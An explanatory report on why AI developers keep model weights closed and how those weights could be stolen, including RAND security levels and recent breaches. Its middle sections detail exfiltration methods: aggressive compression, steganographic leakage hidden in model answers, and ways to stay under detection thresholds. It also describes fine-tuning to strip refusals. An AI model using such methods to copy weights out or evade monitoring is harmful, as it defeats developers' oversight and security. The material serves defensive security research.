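# Closed model weights as a security measure for AI developers that supply governments

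## What are closed model weights, and why do developers keep them private?

Model weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that an AI model acquires in training and that determine how it answers. A model has closed weights when its developer does not publish them. Customers then use the model through a service or, less often, an installation that the developer controls. Most frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, keep their weights closed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their best models, including to governments, without publishing the weights. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's ranking on 1 September 2026 had closed weights and the next four had open ones.

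The developers defend this secrecy partly as a security measure. Whether it improves security depends on what someone with a copy of the weights can do that a paying customer cannot.

### The file, and what it costs to make

A language model works on text cut into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. To produce an answer, a computer turns the request's tokens into numbers and combines them with the weights through many layers of arithmetic to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Engineers call this inference, or running the model, and it doesn't change the weights.

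Training sets the weights. The developer starts with more or less random numbers, has the model predict the next token of existing text, measures the error, and adjusts the weights in the direction that would have reduced it. For a large model, this process covers trillions of tokens. Later rounds, known as post-training, teach the model to follow instructions, reason through problems and refuse some requests. Anyone who has the weights can continue training from where the developer stopped, which engineers call fine-tuning.

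Producing a model's weights takes far more computing than using them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives figures for two models whose weights the company published. The larger has about 117 billion weights, and training it took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, equivalent to a thousand chips running continuously for nearly three months. The finished file is 60.8 gibibytes, small enough to fit on a USB stick, and the model runs on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

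The best closed models may well need far more hardware than that. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, noted in its study of published weights that large models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres. Running a copy also requires software that fits the model's design. But these obstacles are small compared with training the model, which anyone who has the file can skip.

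### Safeguards inside the weights and around them

Business customers mostly use a closed model through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a request over a network to the computers that host the model, which send back an answer. A chat website works the same way, except that the user types the request into a text box. In both cases, the weights stay on the host's computers.

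Some safeguards are part of the weights, so every copy of the weights includes them. For gpt-oss, for example, OpenAI filtered harmful material, especially on hazardous biology, out of the training text so that the model would learn less of it, and then trained the model to refuse a wide range of requests.

Other safeguards are separate programs and procedures on the host's side. A classifier, usually a smaller AI model, screens requests before they reach the main model, and another may check the answers. Staff can search the logs for abuse, cap the number of requests and close accounts. The filters, classifiers and monitoring around a hosted model make up its safety stack, and a person who copies the weights gets none of it. When OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, it called the accompanying document a model card rather than a system card because other people would build the systems.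 OpenAI also warned that some of them would have to add their own safeguards to match those around its hosted models.

### The degrees between closed and open

Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, but open source requires more than that. Meta's Llama models, for instance, carry restrictive licences and come without the training code. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

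The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes seven degrees of access, from full secrecy to full publication. Outsiders cannot use the most closed models, such as Google's Flamingo, at all. The next three degrees are models that people can use only through a particular application, models with an API, and models that customers can fine-tune through the API without receiving the weights, as OpenAI allowed with GPT-5. People commonly call all four "closed". The open degrees start with downloadable weights and extend to releases that include data and code, with or without restrictions on use. NTIA adds that a developer can give different people different access, for example by giving the weights to vetted researchers but not to the public, or can widen access in stages.

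*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave the middle of this range its name and its theory. Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, observed that a model is both information that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool that they can use on the right computer. Until then, AI researchers had mainly debated which results to publish and which to hold back. Shevlane thought this approach could not work for a technology with both good and bad uses, because anyone who knows enough to use the technology at all can use it for anything.

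His example was DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to get text from it. Users couldn't use the model without that code, but those who found a substitute online could use it without limits. A developer also can't take back information it has released or stop recipients from sharing it.

Structured access means letting people use an AI system while withholding the information they would need to rebuild it. Shevlane divided the methods into two groups. Use controls determine who may use the system, for what, and with which functions. Modification and reproduction controls keep users from getting around those limits by retraining the model or making their own version of it. Suppose a developer does not want its language model to diagnose illnesses. It could remove medical material from the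 training data, but the model would then lack medical knowledge. It could instead vet its customers and turn away those who plan to offer diagnoses, which is far more precise but works only if customers have to go through the developer to use the model.

Shevlane's main early case was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an API from 2020. OpenAI treated some uses, such as extracting keywords from a passage, as generally safe and banned others, such as spam. It judged a third group, including social media posts, case by case.

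In principle, the same approach extends to a copy on the customer's own hardware. The developer can issue licence keys that expire, encrypt the weights, or engineer the model to stop working properly when someone alters it. Shevlane thought this would be difficult because the developer cannot directly watch what happens on somebody else's machine, and he expected such protections to be less secure than a cloud service. Developers face this harder task when a government wants a model on its own premises.

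He also addressed the objection that structured access concentrates power in the companies, which have services to sell and answer to few people for their decisions. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. He doubted that free downloads spread power as evenly as their supporters assume, because everyone can use the model without having any say in how others use it. He listed refusing service to governments that want AI for political repression as a possible benefit of structured access, though a government buying a model may not see it that way.

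### Three meanings of "closed"

The word "closed" covers three conditions that usually occur together but don't have to. The weights may be secret, meaning that the public cannot download them. The developer may have custody of the weights, meaning that it physically or legally holds a copy. The developer may also have operational control of the model, meaning that it can monitor, change, restrict or stop the model while it runs. All three conditions hold for an ordinary service on the developer's own servers, so there is little reason to distinguish them in that case.

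An American nuclear weapons laboratory has had a working copy of a model on its own computer while the weights stayed secret from the public. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported in August 2025 that its supercomputer Venado, which it had moved to a classified network earlier that year, was running OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI had never published o3's weights. When the laboratory announced the partnership, it said the models would be installed on its own machine, and OpenAI, in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, described Venado as a shared resource for researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. A company cannot supervise a model on a classified network the way it supervises its public service. How much it can still see or stop there depends on the contract, the software and whether any of its staff have clearance.

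OpenAI chose differently in a later deal with the US military. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the company said it considered its limits on military use more enforceable because the deployment would be in the cloud only, its safety stack would keep running, and cleared OpenAI personnel would stay involved. None of these reasons concerns whether the public can download the model.

### The developers' reasons

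The commercial reason for keeping weights private is that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio and colleagues, but next to nothing to copy. If a developer publishes the weights, any company with a data centre can offer the same model, and because that company has no training costs to recover, it can charge little more than the price of the computing. The developer then has to match that price or lose customers. A developer that relies on selling access therefore cannot give away its best model unless it has another source of income. Closed developers already face considerable pressure from published models. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open model trailed the leading closed model by three index points at 60% of the price.

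Developers discuss this less readily than safety, but they do sometimes mention it. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, wrote in its safety policy that it must protect its weights and other "resource-intensive outputs" of training. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reproduces the passage in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

The central safety argument is that a model's refusals are a product of training, and that anyone who holds the weights can undo them with more training, at a small fraction of the original training cost. In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI warned that determined attackers could fine-tune the published models to get past refusals or to optimise them directly for harm. Its researchers had tried this. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained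 the model further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, after which it hardly refused anything and was about as capable as before.

If that is right, the safeguards inside a closed model last only as long as the developer keeps control of the file. Magic wrote that its protections against misuse are "generally contingent on the models being securely in our possession". Eleven of the twelve company policies that METR compared in December 2025 contain commitments on securing the weights, and Microsoft described such security as the first priority of its framework.

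The case for keeping weights private also depends on the model being capable of something dangerous once its refusals are removed. OpenAI published gpt-oss because it judged that this model was not. Even the versions its researchers had trained for biological and cyber misuse stayed below the danger level the company calls "High". In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, published in July 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei similarly called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and said the tests should determine whether open ones carry more risk.

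Developers also cannot take back weights once they have published them. Amodei and OpenAI both gave this as a reason for caution, and it matters because nobody can foresee everything a model will be able to do. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability six months after release can ask hosting sites to take the file down. Bengio and colleagues note that this will stop casual users, but it will not remove the copies people have already saved. Sometimes there is no hosting site to ask. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a system for sharing files directly between users that has no central operator. The argument holds even if a particular release is harmless, as long as some releases will be mistakes and a developer with closed weights can still correct its own.

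Hosting a model also lets the developer control its use after release. Every request passes through computers that the developer runs or has arranged for, so it can look for patterns of abuse, improve a filter for all customers at once, cut off an account, or withdraw the model. OpenAI wrote that with published weights it could neither add protections later nor revoke access. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic took its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks after the US government imposed export controls on them, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). No one could have withdrawn them if they had already been on thousands of private machines. But this control also means that customers can lose access to a model they rely on, and that their requests pass through computers they don't control. NTIA names confidentiality as one of the main reasons why hospitals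 and banks may prefer to run a model themselves.

The developers' last reason for keeping weights private is that rivals could benefit from them. Amodei wrote that his greatest worry is that authoritarian governments, especially China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for lasting military superiority or repression. He thought that whether Chinese companies publish their own weights is irrelevant to that danger, but he wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. By his account, distillation can bring Chinese laboratories within a few months of the American frontier despite their having fewer chips. He did not spell out what this implies for Anthropic's own weights, but if a model's answers are that useful to a rival, its weights would be more useful, because they would spare the rival the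 work of imitation and contain whatever imitation misses. For the same reason, a state that cannot download the weights has a motive to steal them.

### Commercial and safety motives together

Recovering the cost of training is a purely commercial motive. The concerns that users could remove safeguards and that a release can't be undone are about safety, and would apply equally to a developer that charged nothing. Hosting the model serves both purposes, because the system that lets a company spot abuse also lets it meter use and bill customers. Keeping the weights from others also serves both, since a foreign laboratory may be both a security threat and a competitor. Shevlane noted this mix of motives in the case of GPT-3, which OpenAI kept behind an API partly for commercial reasons and partly out of concern about uses such as mass-produced disinformation.

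Critics regard the safety argument as cover for commercial interests. The dispute escalated in July 2026, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had come close to the performance of frontier American models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models in an open letter titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They pointed out that much of the internet and some US military and federal agency systems now rely on open-source software. OpenAI and Google also signed the letter, but Anthropic did not, and Amodei had to respond to the accusation that it wanted to protect its closed-model business, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that he had never sought protection from competition. He also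 disputed the signatories' claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely in both cases.

It is hard to tell from the companies' actions whether they keep weights private for profit or for safety, because both motives usually favor the same choice. OpenAI and Google signed the letter and kept selling closed models. Even OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss fits either motive, because the model was weaker than the company's best, so releasing it cost little revenue and, according to OpenAI's own tests, added little danger.

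The difference between the commercial and safety motives is clearer when a government asks for its own copy of the weights. If a ministry pays well to run the model on its own computers, the sale is good business, and the weights stay secret from competitors as long as the ministry guards them. But the sale is less attractive on safety grounds, because the developer would lose some of its ability to monitor, correct and withdraw the model, and would have to worry about the security of one more site.

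## How could closed weights be stolen, and what stops it?

To steal a closed model, a thief has to reach the file that holds the weights and then get a copy out, a step that security engineers call exfiltration. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* notes that the weights can leave a data centre physically, such as on a hard drive, or through its internet connection. Either way, the size of the file helps the defender. A leading model takes up terabytes, so a spy can't memorise it like a password or pick it up in conversation like the idea behind a training method.

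### The ways in

Later work mostly builds on *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, a non-profit American research organisation. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 methods that could help someone obtain the weights. They included a method if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that had never become public.

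The methods fall into nine categories, four of which are common in everyday computer security. Attackers can exploit a software flaw to run their own code, use a stolen or guessed password, break the system that controls access, or bypass that system, for example by finding a poorly protected second copy of the file. A fifth category is exploiting weaknesses specific to AI systems. The remaining four are wiretaps and other unusual ways into a network, including reading the signals that equipment gives off; physical intrusion; tampering with suppliers' products; and human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired.

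Many real breaches are mundane. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's own computer, more than two years after the maker had released a fix. Recruiting an insider is also easier than people tend to assume, because the recruiter can lie about who they represent. For example, someone who claims to be working for transparency might approach an employee who thinks the company should be more open.

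Each category can offer a separate path to the weights, so even excellent protection against hackers won't stop a bribed engineer. The experts largely agreed about how feasible ordinary hacking is, but disagreed about spying on leaked signals and about how many undisclosed software flaws a state can draw on. RAND thought its assessments might well understate the danger. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the public never hears about most of the major state operations they know of.

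### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their people, time, money and existing access, and defined a security level for each class. A system is at security level 3 (SL3), for example, if it can probably withstand the third class. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Rough size of the operation | Characteristic measures |
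|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Access controls and logs, multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, monitoring of all copies, encryption with managed keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Central storage, approval by more than one person, restricted software interfaces, two independent layers of security |
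| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state powers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state powers | Completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

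The scale is still in use. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five classes of attacker to the know-how behind AI models and keeps the 2024 levels for the weights.

SL4 and SL5 differ in how high a priority a state places on stealing the model. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred SL4-level operations a year, but only a handful at SL5. A developer whose model serves an army or an intelligence service has more reason than most to fear being the target of an SL5-level operation.

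In 2024, RAND thought that SL5 was not yet achievable and that developers would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described the SL5 Task Force, which she co-leads. The group has about 40 people from across the industry and aims to give American developers the option of SL5 within three years. She said it was an open question whether a model could still answer requests at all under SL5. She also wanted developers to treat AI models as possible insiders.

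The levels are expert estimates of what a developer would need, and RAND did not intend them as a compliance standard. The experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

A developer first has to know where its weights are. At SL2, it keeps them on servers, never on laptops, encrypts them, and holds the keys in a separate management system. It also either blocks unauthorised copying or regularly searches its network for stray copies. RAND considers this a prerequisite for many other protections, because guarding one copy does little if a researcher has left another on an ordinary server. These measures work mainly against opportunists, who look for the easiest way in. They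 do not stop an employee with legitimate access to the guarded copy, and RAND names insiders as one of the biggest remaining risks at SL2.

Two-person approval addresses that risk at SL3. The system won't carry out an employee's sensitive request, such as moving the weights to other servers, until a second authorised person approves it. This stops a disgruntled employee who acts alone, and an outsider with one stolen login, who would also have to deceive or compromise a second person. Two employees working together can still defeat it, as can an attacker who finds a flaw in the software that enforces it.

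Most staff need to run, test or further train the model, which doesn't require reading the weights file itself. At SL3, they do this through simple, heavily checked software that makes the weights difficult to copy. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Restricted interfaces partly settle this disagreement because they let more people work with a model without being able to take it.

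Rules enforced only in software offer limited protection against intelligence services, which may know of software flaws that nobody else has found. RAND wants hardware to enforce the critical rules from SL4 upwards. It also recommended developing a specialised device that would hold the weights and run the model without releasing the file. Two years later, for *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts to rank what the field needs most. A tamper-proof hardware module for weights was still on the list, in eighth place, and confidential computing, which protects the weights even while a processor is using them, came fourth.

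### How long the file takes to leave

Suppose an attacker has got past all of this and controls the server that runs the model, but cannot carry anything out of the building. The time needed to steal the weights is then:

time = file size ÷ (compression factor × outgoing rate)

The compression factor is how many times smaller the thief can make the file, and the outgoing rate is how much data the thief can send per second. A model with a trillion one-byte weights is one terabyte. At 100 kilobytes a second, the thief would need ten million seconds, or about 116 days, to send it all. Compressing the file tenfold first would cut that to about 12 days.

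The defender can control the outgoing rate. Ryan Greenblatt made a detailed case for limiting it in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, first published in 2024. If the limit is low enough, attackers can take over the server completely and still fail to get the weights out. The developer therefore has to control only how much data leaves through a cable, which is simpler than securing every program on the server. RAND's experts argued heatedly about the idea. Some thought it would be very effective and barely affect customers, while others thought it would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

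The limit on outgoing data has to be high enough to carry customers' answers. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) assumes that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. For 100 million daily users, that adds up to three terabytes a day. A thief who could use all of that capacity could take out a one-terabyte model in eight hours. In practice, a thief can use only a small part of it, because customers would notice if their answers turned into gibberish.

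Greenblatt suggested ways to reduce the data that has to leave the data centre holding the valuable model. The developer would keep that model in an inner centre and serve customers from an outer one. Both would also hold a weaker model, trained to imitate the valuable one, that the developer could accept losing. The outer centre would use the weaker model to work out most of an answer, and the inner centre would send only corrections. When the weaker model predicts the next word with near certainty, the correction takes up almost no data. Greenblatt thought this might shrink answers a hundredfold, though he called himself radically uncertain about it. The inner centre could also withhold the valuable model's intermediate reasoning and discarded drafts.

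He gave a 25% chance that limits of this kind could cheaply force attackers to turn to physical theft, and a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful defence. His estimate assumed that a developer's best model produces only moderately more text over its lifetime than it was trained on. He acknowledged that the scheme would work less well for cheaper models that customers use heavily. He also noted that attackers who controlled the server could use the model there, unmonitored, without copying the file out.

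A small, dedicated installation can have a much tighter limit. If 2,000 officials at a ministry each receive 30 kilobytes of text a day, together they need 60 megabytes a day. With the connection limited to that amount, a thief who could use all of it would need about 46 years to copy out a one-terabyte model, or more than four and a half years after tenfold compression. But the limit depends on what the officials use the model for. If each of them also generates one 1.5-megabyte picture a day, the limit has to rise to about three gigabytes, and the thief could copy out the compressed model in 33 days.

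RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a data center design that divides the system into separate parts and uses data diodes, links that carry data in only one direction. Limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for most customers, but RAND recommends it for national security and emergency response. RAND says existing technology is enough to build it, but for now it recommends starting detailed design and prototyping.

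Enforcing the limit in hardware slows every remote attacker, including a state, but it doesn't stop someone from removing a disk, so whoever hosts the installation has to guard the building and vet the staff.

### How small a thief can make the file

Companies already compress their models, commonly by a factor of two and sometimes four, to make them cheaper to run. They cannot go much further, because the compressed model still has to work well and quickly. Brown and colleagues realised that a thief can compress the model further, smuggle out a badly damaged copy, and repair it later with some additional training.

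They worked out what this would mean for a thief who controls a company's server, poses as many ordinary customers, and hides pieces of the file in the answers to them. The number of days needed is:

T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

Here M is the size of the model, c is the fraction of that size left after compression, E is the amount of data each customer receives per day, N is the number of fake customers, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing each day, the thief's chance of finishing undetected is (1 − p)^T.

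Their example was a model like GPT-4, which they assumed has 1.8 trillion weights of two bytes each. They assumed the thief could use up to 200,000 fake customers and a tenth of each answer to carry stolen data. If customers receive only text, the formula gives 6,000 days to steal the full file and 188 days to steal a file compressed 32-fold. If the chance of detection is 0.1% a day, as they assumed, compression raises the thief's chance of success from 0.25% to 83%. If every customer also receives one picture a day, the theft takes 118 days without compression and less than four with it.

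These results depend heavily on the assumed chance of detection. If it is 1% a day instead, the thief who needs 188 days succeeds only 15% of the time. The model also keeps this chance the same however much data the thief sends, a limitation that Brown and colleagues acknowledge. It also leaves out the computing that the thief would have to do on the victim's server to compress the file.

Researchers tested small open models to find out how much a thief could compress stolen weights. Their method replaces groups of weights with the closest entries from a short list of typical patterns, so the thief has to send only the list and a record of which entry replaces each group. The thief then rebuilds an approximate model and trains it further. The researchers reduced Qwen2-1.5B, a Chinese model with 1.5 billion weights, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge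 test, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. When a leading conventional method compressed the model to a similar size, its score fell to the level of random guessing. The further training used a billion tokens, about 0.01% of what the developer had used. The same training applied to random weights produced a useless model, so the ability must have come from the compressed weights.

Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although their figures give about 14-fold. At nearly 28-fold, the score dropped to 48.4%. A model with 7 billion weights, which they repaired with far less training, fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about tenfold compression. They also suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, perhaps 160-fold for one with 70 billion weights. But they measured only how closely that model's compressed weights matched the originals, not whether it still worked. The evidence for roughly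 tenfold compression is therefore good, at least for a thief able to repair the model, but hundredfold compression is still speculative. Even with tenfold compression, a traffic limit has to be ten times stricter to delay a theft by the same amount of time.

### Checking that outgoing answers are real

The thief in this scenario has to hide the weights inside normal-looking answers, a technique known as steganography, because a simple filter would catch them if they were sent as long strings of numbers. For example, the choice between "big" and "large" in a fluent answer could stand for a one or a zero, which the filter would miss.

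*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposed catching such choices by repeating the model's computation. The server uses a sequence of pseudo-random numbers to choose each token from the model's probabilities. A starting number, called the seed, determines the whole sequence, so anyone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can work out which tokens the server should have chosen.

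In their system, a gateway between the server and the customers logs every prompt and answer, along with the seed and model version. A separate, trusted computer picks some of these exchanges at random, without revealing the choice to the server. It reruns them and compares the new tokens with the logged ones, and the security team investigates any large discrepancies. Checking an answer is faster than generating it because the computer already has the full text and can examine every position at once.

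Uncompromised servers also produce some mismatches. Processors round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy they are, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. To stay undetected, a thief has to hide the stolen data among these normal mismatches. In tests on Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues cut the amount of data that could leak unnoticed to less than 0.5%, which would slow a thief down more than 200-fold. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would then take over 200 days instead of about one.

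The system is meant to help developers move from SL3 to SL4. It is designed to work even if an attacker has taken complete control of the server, but it relies on the gateway's logs, the checking computer and the random selection remaining secure. It also assumes that the attacker cannot steal the hardware or send data in another way, such as through the timing of messages.

False alarms are a practical problem because a check that runs for months has many chances to raise one. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested a rule that raises an alarm as soon as Rinberg and colleagues' method classes a single token as dangerous. The rule raised false alarms on nearly every honest server. It also missed every thief who didn't know the seed, because such a thief picks likely tokens, which the method classes only as suspicious. Rinberg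 and colleagues had not specified how to combine the evidence from many tokens, so this rule is just one way of using their method.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead keep a running score across whole answers. The score starts at one and rises when answers contain more mismatches than honest traffic would produce, especially where the leading tokens were not close to a tie. A score of 200 triggers the alarm. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, no matter how long the check runs, as long as honest traffic keeps resembling the sample used to set up the system. On four open models, this method caught every thief who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms.

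A thief who knows the seed can tell which tokens are nearly tied and alter only those. The new method caught some of these thieves but not all. On one model, it missed a leak of 0.03 bits per token in every simulated run of 250 answers. At that rate, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 260 trillion tokens. If a token is about four bytes, the service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would need almost three years to leak the model, or about 105 days if the thief compressed it tenfold. But a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens. A compromised server can also leak customers' prompts this way, and a foreign intelligence service may value a short extract from them more than the model.

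### Defences built into the weights

Brown and colleagues also tested three ways of changing the weights themselves to make theft harder or easier to trace. The simplest was to make the file harder to compress. Compression relies on patterns, so they trained a small model further while penalising similarities between the rows of numbers in its weights. This made the weights only 3% to 10% harder to compress, far too little to offset a tenfold reduction in size.

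Another defence, which Buck Shlegeris suggested in 2023, changes the weights at regular intervals without changing the model's answers. This is possible because many different sets of weights produce exactly the same results. Someone who steals the file slowly would end up with pieces of different versions that do not fit together. But Brown and colleagues found that standard mathematics can undo much of the change, and they got a single recovered layer working again with only a few dozen training steps. Recovering a whole model proved much harder. The defence might therefore still delay a patient thief, but they did not consider it secure.

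Brown and colleagues thought watermarking was the most promising of the three. The developer makes tiny changes to randomly chosen weights, which together encode when and where it installed that copy. If a stolen model turns up later, the developer can read the mark to find which server the model came from, fix the weakness there and perhaps go to court. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one processor, and it could still be read perfectly after the model was trained on another 1.2 million tokens. But they did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it, and 1.2 million tokens is far less training than their own method for repairing a compressed model, which used up to a billion.

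A watermark does not prevent theft, but it may deter an employee or a rival company, because either could face prosecution if the stolen model were discovered. A foreign intelligence service has less to fear, because it can run the model on its own classified computers, where the developer will never examine the weights.

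## How well are the weights protected today?

At the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic can probably keep criminals away from their weights, but they cannot count on stopping a leading intelligence service. The Financial Times reported on 4 December that security reviews had reached this conclusion, and Anthropic's own description of its defences is largely consistent with it.

### The December reviews

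Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3, the level at which a developer should withstand criminal syndicates and insiders. Hamza Faisal's summary of the story for the technology site Paktechstan, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026), quoted Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security. She said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below the level needed to keep out a state as capable as China, and that the warnings went back years.

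Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), thought the companies' spending on security did not match what they say about the risks. She said they could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to the exact rating, because an outsider can't test whether the protections a company has announced work on every server, and may not know about unannounced ones. But the lack of access could have made Anthropic's rating too high as easily as too low. Reuters could not verify the story, and the ratings came from two unnamed people, so it remains uncertain whether the companies are at SL3 or slightly below it. There is much less doubt that they fall short of SL4, because Anthropic had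 already admitted that its defences were not built to stop the most capable states.

### What the companies say about themselves

An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the security of the company's model weights under its current standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). This level belongs to Anthropic's own scale, not RAND's. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, the standard covers criminal hackers, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It excludes sophisticated insiders, as well as state attackers who combine several software flaws that nobody else knows about. Anthropic admits in its report that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet meet a standard that covers these attackers.

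RAND's SL3 is supposed to withstand an employee who already has access, but Anthropic's standard does not cover the more sophisticated insiders. Anthropic therefore doesn't claim to meet all of SL3's requirements, and Rosen's "not even fully" is close to the company's own account.

Until May 2025, Anthropic's standard was slightly more demanding, because it explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That month, the company amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, according to the change log for its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). It called the revision minor. In the same month, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed under the standard. Excluding these insiders is awkward for a developer that supplies armies and intelligence services.

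The appendix lists ten protections. Two people must approve access to the weights, and Anthropic limits outgoing traffic. Staff need hardware security keys and authorised devices, computers run only approved software, and people with powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Anthropic also restricts cloud file storage to certain locations, divides its network into separate parts, rejects sensitive operations from unapproved locations, and monitors centrally for unusual activity.

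Six of the ten have caveats, but Anthropic blacked these out and didn't indicate which six they apply to. It had good reason to, since the caveats would help an attacker, but a ministry reading the public version can't tell whether, for example, the traffic limit applies at every data centre.

Anthropic expects theft of its model weights to become harder to prevent. It keeps adding computing capacity from different providers, some with less mature security than others, and every new site gives attackers another way in. Models are also improving faster than defences, which makes attackers more capable. The company's other precautions add to the danger, because a state that can no longer get an account under a false name or train on the model's answers has more reason to steal the weights.

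A thief could also get more than the product on sale. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same weights. Anthropic offered Fable to the general public with more classifiers around it, but offered Mythos only to invited organisations after finding that the model was much better at hacking. Anyone who stole Fable's weights would therefore have had Mythos. By August, Anthropic also had a somewhat stronger model, Model 2, which it used only internally. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, published in his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the theft of Model 2 would be "extremely bad" and that ASL-3 precautions were not good enough for it.

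In the safety policies that METR reviewed, other developers commit to protecting their weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves as their models become more dangerous, but these commitments don't describe their present security. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, puts frontier companies in general at about SL3. Anthropic's remark that no frontier developer can stop the strongest attackers also applies to Google and OpenAI, but Anthropic is their competitor and does not run their systems.

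### What intruders have taken so far

In the incidents that have become public, outsiders obtained internal information, source code and the use of models, but no one has confirmed that they obtained the weights. In 2023, a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to attacksurfaceai. Such information can help a rival train a better model, but the rival still has to pay for the training. Anthropic exposed some of its source code in 2026. The code may help an attacker find flaws, but it doesn't provide a working copy of the model because the weights are in a separate file.

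In another incident at Anthropic, intruders did get to use one of its most capable models. A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in their work platform to get an API key, a kind of password that lets software send requests to a model. The key gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. The flaw stayed open for several weeks, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors could reach Mythos Preview for about two of those weeks, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests about biology. In what appears to be an account of the same breach, attacksurfaceai wrote that an unauthorised group reached the model on the day of its limited launch.

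Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip in April 2026. It contained the breach within 90 minutes and closed the flaw the same day. It said the contractors had not accessed any weights or customer data.

Anthropic could cut off the contractors' access because they never had the weights. But keeping the weights secret did not stop the contractors from using the model, and they used it with fewer safeguards than an authorised customer would normally face. An attacker who needs a model for only a few days, to plan one operation or find one software flaw, may not need to steal the weights.

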